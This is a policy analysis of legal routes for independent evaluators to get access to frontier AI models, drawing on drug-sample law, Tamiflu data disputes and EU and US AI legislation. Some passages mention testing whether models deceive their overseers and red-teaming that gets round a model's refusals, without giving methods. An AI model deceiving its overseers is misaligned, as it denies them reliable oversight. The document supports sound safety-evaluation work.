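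At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to children and vulnerable adults. Those cases could produce outside checks on how ChatGPT treats its users, but they have little to do with unreleased models. The FTC may have a broader case. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. An FTC order could cover both companies and require assessors like those in the Facebook order, although an investigation does not always lead to a complaint.

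On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot control their systems and "must be stopped". The plaintiffs want to halt frontier development, which is a far more drastic remedy than access, and a court may well refuse it. But if they settled the case in return for independent testing, they would be parties to the agreement and could enforce it themselves, which would solve the *Blue Chip* problem for them.

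An evaluator might bring a similar suit. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could meet that requirement by diverting staff time to counter an insurer's allegedly unlawful policy. A non-profit evaluator that spent staff time countering a lab's misconduct could make the same argument, even if it had lost no income.

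The evaluator would still need to identify a practice that was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a lab's refusal to share an unreleased model is probably none of these on its own. The evaluator would have a better case if the lab had told customers that it welcomed independent testing of all its models while turning testers away. A court might then order the lab to correct its statements, but access would have to come from a settlement. The lab could also avoid the dispute by promising less outside testing in the first place.

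## How did outsiders win access to drugs, trial data and patented seeds?

Generic drug makers won a court-enforceable right to buy drug samples after about a decade of slow antitrust suits persuaded Congress to pass a law. Medical reviewers got the full trial data on the flu drug Tamiflu through years of public pressure, helped by an EU law on official documents. Crop scientists who wanted to test patented seeds settled for voluntary agreements with the seed companies. The drug-sample law is the most useful precedent for the evaluator in the test case because it lets an outsider demand a product without proving that the owner is a monopolist. However, it covers only products already approved for sale, and the outsiders it helps are competitors with a lot of money at stake.

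### Why generic firms needed samples

A generic firm can get its drug approved in the United States without repeating the original trials. It usually has to show that the body absorbs its version at about the same rate and to the same extent as the brand-name drug, and it needs some of the brand-name drug for that test. US law allows this kind of testing before the drug's patents expire. Most firms buy the drug from a wholesaler.

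Some drugs are too dangerous to sell that way. Thalidomide, which doctors now use against a blood cancer, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a safety programme for such a drug that, for example, allows only registered pharmacies to supply it to registered patients. A generic firm then has to ask the brand-name company for samples. The *Federal Trade Commission's Brief as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a 2014 case about thalidomide, shows why the company might refuse. The first generic version usually costs 20% to 30% less than the original, and later ones bring discounts of 85% or more.

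The 2007 law that authorised these safety programmes already forbade companies to use them to "block or delay" approval of a generic drug. The FDA also wrote letters assuring some companies that they could sell samples for testing without breaking the safety rules. But neither the law nor the letters gave generic firms a way to force a sale.

### Actelion and Celgene

Actelion sold Tracleer, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Generic firms began asking it for samples in June 2010, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (2024). They offered to pay the market price and follow the safety rules, but Actelion refused. In 2012 it asked a court to declare that it had no duty to sell. The generic firms countersued under antitrust law, and after the judge let their claims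 proceed, Actelion settled by agreeing to supply some of them. Tracleer's patent expired in November 2015, but generic versions did not reach the market until 2019.

A health plan for federal employees sued over the delay. The judge dismissed its case in 2019, an appeals court revived it, and in 2024 the judge ruled that a jury should decide whether Actelion's safety concern was a pretext. Actelion had given samples to academic researchers without requiring them to follow the safety programme. It had also told one generic drug maker that its right to refuse was "not premised on the existence" of that programme. Cohen Milstein (2026), a law firm in the case, reports that the two sides settled for $65 million, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start in March 2026.

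Celgene, which sold thalidomide and a successor called Revlimid, held out even longer. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2014), the generic firm Mylan said it had first asked for thalidomide samples in October 2004, ten years before it sued. Karst (2015), in *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation*, reports that the judge let Mylan's monopolisation claims go ahead, including one based on essential facilities. She held that Mylan could bring them even if it had never done business with Celgene before, and the Maryland judge later took the same view. Both rulings are more generous than many others on refusals to deal. But both companies were already selling their drugs to other customers, so the rulings would do little to help someone who wants an unreleased model.

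Celgene's safety concern may have been sincere. An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, says that Celgene had supplied companies that documented how they would prevent harm to unborn children, and that Mylan had declined to provide the information Celgene asked for. *Partial Win Likely For Celgene In Mylan Antitrust Suit* (Wichert, 2017) reports that the judge indicated Celgene could probably be liable for refusing to supply samples after Mylan's testing protocols had been approved, but not before. She ruled along those lines in 2018. Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M* reports that Celgene then paid Mylan $62 million to settle, a few months before the trial.

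These plaintiffs had advantages that an AI evaluator would lack. Actelion did not dispute that it had monopoly power. The generic firms wanted to pay full price for a product already on sale, and they could show antitrust injury because the refusals kept them out of a market. Even so, nine years passed between the first request to Actelion and the first generic version of Tracleer. The Federal Trade Commission was still investigating such conduct in 2014. It later won at trial against Martin Shkreli, whose company had used restrictive supply agreements to keep generic firms from getting enough Daraprim for testing. An appeals court did not uphold that result until 2024.

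### The CREATES Act

In December 2019 Congress passed the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act. It lets anyone seeking to develop a generic drug for approval, or a comparable version of a biological medicine, sue a company that will not sell them samples.

The developer must prove that it sent a written request by registered or certified mail to a named officer of the company, giving a contact person and a delivery address. It must also show that the company did not deliver enough of the drug within 31 days, and that the developer had not obtained enough elsewhere by the time it sued. The developer decides how much it needs for its tests. It does not have to define a market or prove antitrust injury, and the company's motive for refusing does not affect whether it must supply the drug.

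The company must sell at or below the drug's wholesale list price, without discriminating between buyers or adding any conditions. It has three defences:

- It was no longer making or marketing the drug when the request arrived, and neither it nor its distributors had any stock to sell.
- It sells through wholesalers, has not restricted their sales to developers, and the developer can buy enough from them.
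- It offered to sell on the required terms within 14 days, and the developer did not accept within seven. If the drug has a restrictive safety programme, the limits are 20 and ten days.

For a drug with such a programme, the developer must first get authorisation from the FDA, which has 120 days to respond. If the developer plans tests on people, it must show that it will protect them about as well as the safety programme would. The authorisation states that selling the samples will not violate the programme, so the company can no longer cite its safety duties to refuse. Coleman notes in *Overview*, a presentation for the FDA, that a developer whose request is rejected faces a new 120-day wait when it reapplies.

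If the developer wins, the court must order the company to supply the samples without delay and to pay the developer's legal costs. If the company delayed without a legitimate business reason or disobeyed the order, the court must also award the developer enough money to deter further refusals, up to the company's revenue from the drug between day 31 and the day it delivers. A company with a legitimate reason for the delay can avoid this award but must still supply the samples. The court can also order delivery before it decides how much the company owes.

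The Act also protects the company from liability if the developer handles the drug unsafely. Carrier (2019) told Congress that the bill answered each of the drug companies' objections, with the authorisation addressing safety and this shield addressing liability. *Don't sell out safety*, an earlier article on similar proposals, had argued that weakening restricted distribution would put patients at risk.

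### How firms have used the Act

Few disputes have reached court. DLA Piper's *Teva v. Amicus* (2021) describes the first. In August 2020 the generic firm Teva asked Amicus for two packs of Galafold, a drug for a rare inherited disease. Amicus took almost nine months to supply them, despite the 31-day deadline. Teva had meanwhile asked for 25 more packs, and Amicus offered two. Teva sued in July 2021 and dropped the case soon afterwards, once Amicus agreed to provide what it wanted, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*.

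The second dispute was about who counts as a developer. In January 2024 the drug company Eisai asked a court to declare that NewLife Medicals could not sue it over samples of Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug. Swan explains that Eisai doubted NewLife meant to develop its own version and suspected it would pass the samples to others, some of them abroad. Eisai dropped the case after the two companies talked, so no court decided whether a company can refuse a requester whose stated purpose it doubts.

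Supporters see this lack of litigation as success. Kades (2021), in *A Canary in the Coal Mine*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Act had "effectively eliminated" two tactics for delaying generic drugs. The generic industry says companies have almost entirely stopped withholding samples. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 safety authorisations and denied only two.

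Another possible explanation, from Cox (2024) in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, is that the penalties are so heavy that companies hand over samples even when a request is unjustified. Cox, a partner at a US law firm, considers the Act unconstitutional as well as unfair. He rightly complains that nobody publishes figures on requests, quantities or delays. The FDA used to list the drugs for which generic firms had reported trouble getting samples, but FDA's *Access to Product Samples* says the agency took the list down because such complaints go to companies and courts under the Act. The Act has probably made samples much easier to get, but it is hard to say how much easier.

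### The Tamiflu data

The Tamiflu dispute was about information instead of samples. Governments had stockpiled the drug in case of a flu pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. In 2006 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had accepted that it did. Three years later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that this conclusion relied on a summary of ten trials, funded by the drug's maker, Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in medical journals. Cochrane's reviewers set out to get the rest:

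- **2009:** Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement that would have kept even the agreement secret, and the reviewers refused to sign. In December Roche promised full reports, but it sent only about 3,000 pages, containing the opening parts of the reports on ten trials.
- **2011:** The reviewers got more than 25,000 further pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, using the public's right to request documents from EU bodies. The agency did not have complete reports for every trial.
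- **2012:** The medical journal *BMJ* began publishing its correspondence with Roche to embarrass the company into releasing the rest.
- **2013:** Roche agreed in April to hand over its reports and delivered them over the following months.
- **2014:** Cochrane published a new review of Tamiflu and a similar drug, based on the full reports of 46 trials.

The new review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It also found that the drug caused nausea and vomiting, but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital or prevented serious complications. By then the UK alone had spent more than £400 million stockpiling the drug.

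The argument continued even with the data available. In a 2015 paper in *The Lancet*, Dobson and colleagues analysed Roche's records of individual patients and found fewer chest infections needing antibiotics and fewer hospital admissions. A foundation that Roche had supported paid for their work. But critics could now check both conclusions against the trial reports.

The EMA changed its rules because of this and similar disputes. Under a policy adopted in October 2014, it publishes the trial reports that companies submit with new applications once it has reviewed those applications. Companies can propose redacting commercially confidential material, but the agency decides whether to accept the redactions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected two drug companies' attempts to stop the agency from releasing reports to people who had requested them.

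The policy still has large gaps. It does not cover individual patients' records, which the EMA had planned to add later. The agency stopped publishing most reports in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and only began again, in stages, in September 2023. For older drugs, researchers still have to request the documents.

An AI version of this policy would be cheap for evaluators because they could read the results of tests the lab had already paid for. But a regulator would have to collect those results first, and the policy would not let anyone run new tests. If the lab had never tested whether its model would deceive people, the published file would contain no results on that.

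### Research on patented seeds

Farmers who buy genetically modified seeds must accept a licence, and in the 2000s those licences commonly barred research. In February 2009, 26 specialists in corn insects complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that produce their own insecticide. They wrote that "no truly independent research" could legally be done on many important questions about these crops. Most worked at public universities, and they withheld their names because they feared the seed companies would cut them off.

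Scientists could ask a company for permission, but the company could later withdraw it. Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota had permission from three companies to compare how well their corn resisted rootworms, a major pest. He had to stop the study when one of them, Syngenta, withdrew its permission.

The EPA relied on university scientists for independent advice about the crops, so the companies had reason to take the complaint seriously even though the agency did not order them to do anything. The companies met some of the scientists that summer, and the industry's trade association then published principles for research on seeds already on sale. Companies began signing broad agreements with universities, so researchers no longer had to ask permission for each experiment and could publish without the company's approval.

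Researchers did publish unwelcome findings. In 2011 Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to one type of Monsanto corn. But the agreements cover only universities that sign them, and a researcher whose university has no agreement cannot demand one. The agreements also generally exclude breeding, reverse engineering and seeds not yet on sale.

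The seed scientists got a workable agreement in under a year, much faster than the generic firms or the Tamiflu reviewers, because they asked for something the companies could grant without giving up much. They also had the least protection of the three if a company changed its mind. The AI labs' current offers to evaluators resemble the seed agreements, although the labs have been more generous with unreleased products. All three groups got access late in a product's life. The CREATES Act covers approved drugs, the EMA releases trial data only after it has finished with an application, and the seed agreements start when the seeds go on sale.

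### A CREATES-style right for the test case

A law based on the CREATES Act could give the refused evaluator a right along these lines:

1. **Who may ask.** Any evaluator that a public body has certified as competent, independent and secure.
2. **What it may ask for.** Study access to any frontier model that the lab's own staff are testing or using, including a safeguard-minimised version if one exists.
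3. **How it asks.** In writing, to a named executive, with the tests it plans to run and the computing it needs.
4. **When the lab must respond.** The lab offers terms within seven days and provides access within 14.
5. **On what terms.** The lab charges every evaluator at the same rate, no more than the cost of the computing, and adds no conditions beyond the security rules in the evaluator's certificate.
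6. **What the lab can say in its defence.** It does not have the model or version requested, or it made a suitable offer that the evaluator ignored.
7. **What happens if it refuses.** A court orders access at once, awards legal costs, and adds a penalty for each day of delay.
8. **Who bears the risk.** The lab is not liable for harm that results from the evaluator breaking the security rules.

In the test case, the evaluator would have to show only its certificate, its request and the date. The lab could not avoid granting access by giving a better reason for refusing.

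Several of these terms differ from the drug law because the model is unreleased. The FDA authorises samples drug by drug. If an evaluator needed authorisation for each model, the agency's 120 days and the lab's 31 would total about five months, and the lab might have released the model by then. Certifying the evaluator in advance would avoid most of that wait. The penalty would also need a new basis, because the maximum award under the CREATES Act depends on the product's revenue during the delay, which would normally be zero for an unreleased model. A share of the lab's total revenue would be a better deterrent.

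### Where the comparison breaks down

Generic firms, like the telephone carriers, are competitors with enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit, but a non-profit evaluator is not in that position. Recovering its legal costs and receiving the penalty would help, but the evaluator would have another reason to hesitate. A generic firm may need a brand-name company's samples only once or twice for each drug, while an evaluator needs access to every new model. If it sued a lab, it might win access to one model but lose the goodwill of the lab's staff for the next. The crop scientists who withheld their names had the same worry. A public body that could enforce the right itself would reduce this risk.

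Every pack of a drug also contains the same thing, and the FDA has published guidance on how to test many drugs. Even so, Teva and Amicus disagreed about whether two packs were enough. Evaluators have no comparable standard for how many questions, how much fine-tuning or how many weeks it takes to show that a model is safe. A cautious evaluator could reasonably ask for far more than a lab thinks necessary, and if the law let the evaluator decide, as the CREATES Act does, labs would make Cox's complaint with more justification. A model, unlike a drug, may also change during the tests. A court would find it harder to check whether a lab's engineers had been helpful than whether a box of pills had arrived.

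The largest difference between a drug sample and an AI model is that the model can be copied. A generic drug maker that mishandles a sample can hurt the people exposed to it, but the sample runs out. Someone who stole a copy of a model without its safeguards could use it indefinitely and pass it on. Labs' security objections are therefore more serious than most of the drug companies' were. The liability shield would protect the lab from lawsuits, but victims might have to sue a small non-profit that could not pay them.

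Running the tests on the lab's own computers would remove much of that danger but give the lab more control than a drug company has. Amicus could not interfere with Teva's experiments once it had delivered the packs, but a lab that hosts an evaluator can watch, slow or stop the tests at any time.

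## What do laws written for the purpose already give researchers?

As of December 2026, the EU and US laws on frontier AI do not give outside researchers a right to examine a model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access and send in experts of its choice. California and the states that followed it require labs to disclose information but not to give anyone access. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest labs to hire a licensed auditor, but it has not passed. Only the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers themselves start a process that ends in a binding order, and the order gives them data from large online platforms.

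It matters who picks the outsider. If researchers have a legal right of access, a company cannot turn down a qualified critic in favour of someone friendlier. If the company must hire an auditor, it has to let someone in but chooses whom. If access goes through a regulator, officials decide whom to send and whether to send anyone.

The table compares these laws, a voluntary EU code and a presidential order by the five parts of a guarantee.

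| Law or policy | Who gets access | Who must give it | To what | Main terms | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | Companies with general-purpose models on the EU market | The model, including source code | Commission sets the deadline; findings stay confidential | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
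| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the lab selects | Labs that signed | Released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards | Free access; limits on blocking publication | Commission, indirectly |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers a national regulator has vetted | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users a month | Platform data | Secure handling; results free to the public | Commission: up to 6% of turnover |
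| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Large labs | Published safety documents | Labs may redact | State attorney general: up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Auditors the lab hires | Large and very large labs | Records, staff and systems | Lab sets security rules | Federal and state attorneys general: up to $1 million a day |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, then "trusted partners" | Labs that agree to take part | Models before wider release | Up to 30 days for the government | Nobody |

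### Official evaluations under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Labs have had to test these models and reduce their risks since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine labs on 2 August 2026.

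Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to check whether a lab is obeying the Act when the lab's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission sends the lab a request with its reasons and a deadline. It can ask for access through the model's API or by other technical means, including the source code. That is broad enough to cover white-box access, and probably access to a version of the model with minimised safeguards, if the lab has one.

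The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, possibly including METR or a university team. But they would work on the Commission's behalf and have to follow the Act's confidentiality rules, so they could not publish their findings as freely as METR can under its voluntary arrangements.

If a lab refuses access, an evaluator could try to persuade the Commission to act. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, which is one of the main grounds for an evaluation. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against its developer. A research group has no such right. It can write to the AI Office or the panel, but neither has to act in response.

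The test case also concerns an unreleased model, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A lab could rely on that exemption to keep the Commission away from a model it uses only internally. The Commission could reasonably contest this if the lab plans to sell the model, because under its guidelines the duty to manage systemic risk starts with the main training run, but its argument would be weaker if the lab never meant to sell it. Enforcement is only four months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will read the exemption.

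### What labs promised in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how labs can meet the AI Act's duties. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other labs must show it in other ways. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

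A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test any model with systemic risk before releasing it. The signatory can skip outside testing only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find suitable evaluators.

After release, the Code goes further than any other legal or official text on what evaluators should receive. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

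- the most capable version of the model on the market
- the model's chains of thought, if it produces them
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful.

The lab can provide this access online, on its premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish the criteria it uses to choose between applicants. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or findings if they follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. It cannot block publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase systemic risk.

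These terms are close to what the evaluator in the test case wants, but the lab offers the right version of the model only after public release, which is too late. Before release, the lab has to give some evaluator access, but it can choose a different one. Even after release, an evaluator that meets the published criteria cannot sue the lab under the Code. It can complain to the AI Office, which can consider a signatory's broken promises when deciding whether that signatory has complied with the Act.

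That complaint would still be stronger than any the evaluator could make in the United States. Published criteria let an outsider show that it qualified, and a lab that rejected every critical applicant would struggle to explain why. The main weakness is the phrase "adequate number", since a lab could admit two evaluators and say that was enough.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

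The Digital Services Act regulates online services, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to these services. Data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, must be available to qualified researchers without a regulator's involvement. For internal data, researchers have to go through an official procedure, which opened on 29 October 2025:

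1. The researchers apply to a national regulator, describing their project and the data they need. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide. For most large US companies that country is Ireland.
3. If it approves the project, it orders the platform to provide the data by a set date.
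4. The platform has 15 days to object. It can say only that it does not have the data, or that sharing would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative.
5. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days.

The researchers must use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and publish their results free of charge. Non-profits can qualify as research organisations if their main purpose is scientific research, so METR might be eligible.

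This procedure solves two of the problems that labs' voluntary arrangements leave open. A regulator decides who is competent and independent, and a platform cannot reject a researcher's request because it disliked their last paper. A claim of trade secrecy also starts a negotiation over how to share the data instead of ending the request.

The early results are mixed. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. By then the duty had applied to X for more than two years. A fine that large might persuade a platform to change its procedures, but it does not give researchers the data they missed.

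At least one group, the Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International, went to court itself to get public data from X about Germany's February 2025 election. About two weeks before the vote, a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data. The court later withdrew the order because it found that the case had not been urgent enough for an emergency ruling, but it accepted that the group could sue in Germany. Researchers can therefore try to enforce Article 40 without waiting for the Commission.

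### Does the data include AI?

Article 40 now covers some AI services. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Act, and a designated service has four months to comply. AI features in platforms that were already designated, such as the AI answers in Google Search, can also create the systemic risks that researchers are allowed to study.

For example, a safety researcher could use this to ask for anonymised records of how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in distress or how often it repeats false claims about an election. The Commission's detailed rules also list the results of tests on new features before launch as an example of data researchers may request. So a researcher might obtain OpenAI's past measurements of a risk, provided the risk arises from the service and affects people in the EU.

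But Article 40 gives access to data, not to the model that produced it. Researchers could not use it to fine-tune the model, examine its internal workings or have its safeguards removed. An internal model not yet in ChatGPT probably falls outside the Act. Many safety researchers want to know whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it, which they could rarely learn from user records. Four months is also too long to wait for a decision if researchers want to test a model before its release.

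The structure would still work well for AI models if legislators changed what researchers can request and shortened the wait for access, for example by certifying research groups in advance.

### State laws that make labs disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the oldest of the state laws on frontier AI. It applies most fully to labs that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These labs must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model they release. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

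*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to generate evidence. The law relies on labs to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets government bodies check what the labs say. Outside researchers benefit from the published documents but have no power to test whether they are true.

SB 53 requires a lab's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its report on each model to state how far they were involved. The public can therefore see when a lab used no outside evaluators, but the lab can still release the model.

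SB 53 could help indirectly because it prohibits large labs from violating their own frameworks. If a lab promised in its framework to give METR two weeks with every new model before release, and then refused, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. METR could not sue under the law, and a lab could avoid the risk by writing a vaguer framework.

SB 53 also takes a small step towards use access by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for researchers. The cluster could provide the computing power for experiments on open models, but it would not give anyone access to a lab's best model.

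According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires labs to report a serious incident within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Like California's law, both give the power to demand information to the state, not to independent researchers.

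### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by putting outsiders inside the labs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. A lab's duties would depend on its size. A lab counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large lab, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion.

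A large lab would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the lab could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The lab could require the auditor to work on the lab's premises and restrict what the auditor writes down or takes away.

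A very large lab would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the lab's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Its work would cover models the lab uses only internally, avoiding the AI Act's problem with unreleased models. The IVO would report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any important limits on its access.

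Once hired, an IVO would be in a strong position to get access. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the IVO would have access to unredacted material "at any time". The bill itself is slightly weaker, requiring "timely access upon request", which leaves room to argue about what is timely. A lab that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO could not sue for access, but it could refer the refusal to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had joined the scheme, any of whom could ask a court to order compliance.

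The evaluator in the test case would first have to become an IVO by showing the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. A lab would then have to choose it, and a lab that had just refused it access would probably hire someone else. The evaluator could instead work as a subcontractor for the chosen IVO, since the bill lets IVOs pass specialised work to other organisations. It would then take on the IVO's duties for that work, including confidentiality.

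The bill has one check on a lab that picks an undemanding auditor. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time to test an IVO's findings, for instance after a serious incident. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the lab had ignored its advice. This is a better safeguard than the FTC had when Facebook's assessor missed the Cambridge Analytica leak.

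*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that licensing private verifiers would attract money and talent to a field that badly needs both. It notes that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce now "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". The argument is a good one for the firms that get hired, but other researchers would still have to negotiate access, and a lab that already pays for a statutory audit might be less willing to make time for a second team.

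The bill also requires only one IVO for each lab, and one auditor may miss a lot. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Researchers outside the audit would mostly have to rely on the published version of the report, which the lab could redact to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought excessive, but researchers could not. The bill also exempts reports sent to the Under Secretary from the federal freedom-of-information law, so researchers could not use that law to request them, as the Tamiflu reviewers used the EU equivalent to get thousands of pages from its drug regulator.

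### Where the bills stand

The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. The company had never before backed a federal requirement of that kind. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

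Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the labs use them internally or release them.

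The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be the closest match to the bank supervisors Amodei cited when he promised embedded evaluators. They would not depend on a lab for their next contract, which removes one of the main objections to private auditors. But they would work for the government, and most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI.

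None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form this year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again.

### Federal testing without a duty to take part

The federal government already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with labs. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run such tests since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 President Trump added a second testing system, focused on hacking, through Executive Order 14409.

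The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating labs for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and later to the wider public.

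Trusted partners get early use of the strongest models, which researchers want, but there are no public criteria for becoming one. A group building defences against cyberattacks might be the kind of partner the order is meant to cover and still have no way to show that it qualifies or to challenge a refusal. A group studying whether models deceive their overseers has even less basis for claiming that it qualifies.

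The Federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would help outsiders much as they do under the EU Code. But the proposed assessors would be a small group of established government contractors, so METR or a university laboratory would need a separate route.

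The order is formally voluntary, but labs may have less choice in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration does now. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Labs may well comply because they want to stay on good terms with the administration. An evaluator could not enforce either arrangement in court.

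### A safe harbour for people who already have access

Another kind of law would protect researchers who test models the public can already use. In March 2024 more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues argued for one in a paper because labs' terms of service banned much of what a safety test involves, such as trying to get round a model's refusals. Some researchers had lost their accounts for such testing, and others avoided useful work for fear of losing theirs or being sued.

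The letter's signatories asked labs for two commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second was to have independent reviewers consider researchers' applications for account access, so that a lab could not cut off a critic or give access only to people it liked.

Labs have taken some steps to support outside safety research. In August 2024 Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for ways around its safeguards and offering rewards for serious ones. OpenAI later ran similar programmes for biological risks, which required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, published a standard promise that companies can make to protect good-faith AI research. The most substantial change is the EU Code's ban on retaliation,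 which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have accepted. But the ban covers evaluators a lab has admitted under the Code, so a student who finds a flaw through an ordinary account may not be protected.

### How much legal danger do researchers face?

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren* (2021), which involved a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The law did not apply because he was allowed to access the database, even though he broke the rules on what he could use it for. In 2020, a federal judge held that academics would not commit a crime under the Act by creating fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even if the sites' terms banned such profiles.

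Someone who talks a chatbot out of its refusals through a normal account looks more like these defendants than like someone who breaks into a computer system, but no court has settled the question for AI models. A researcher who kept using a model through new accounts after the lab banned her would face more legal risk, because the lab could argue that it had withdrawn all permission.
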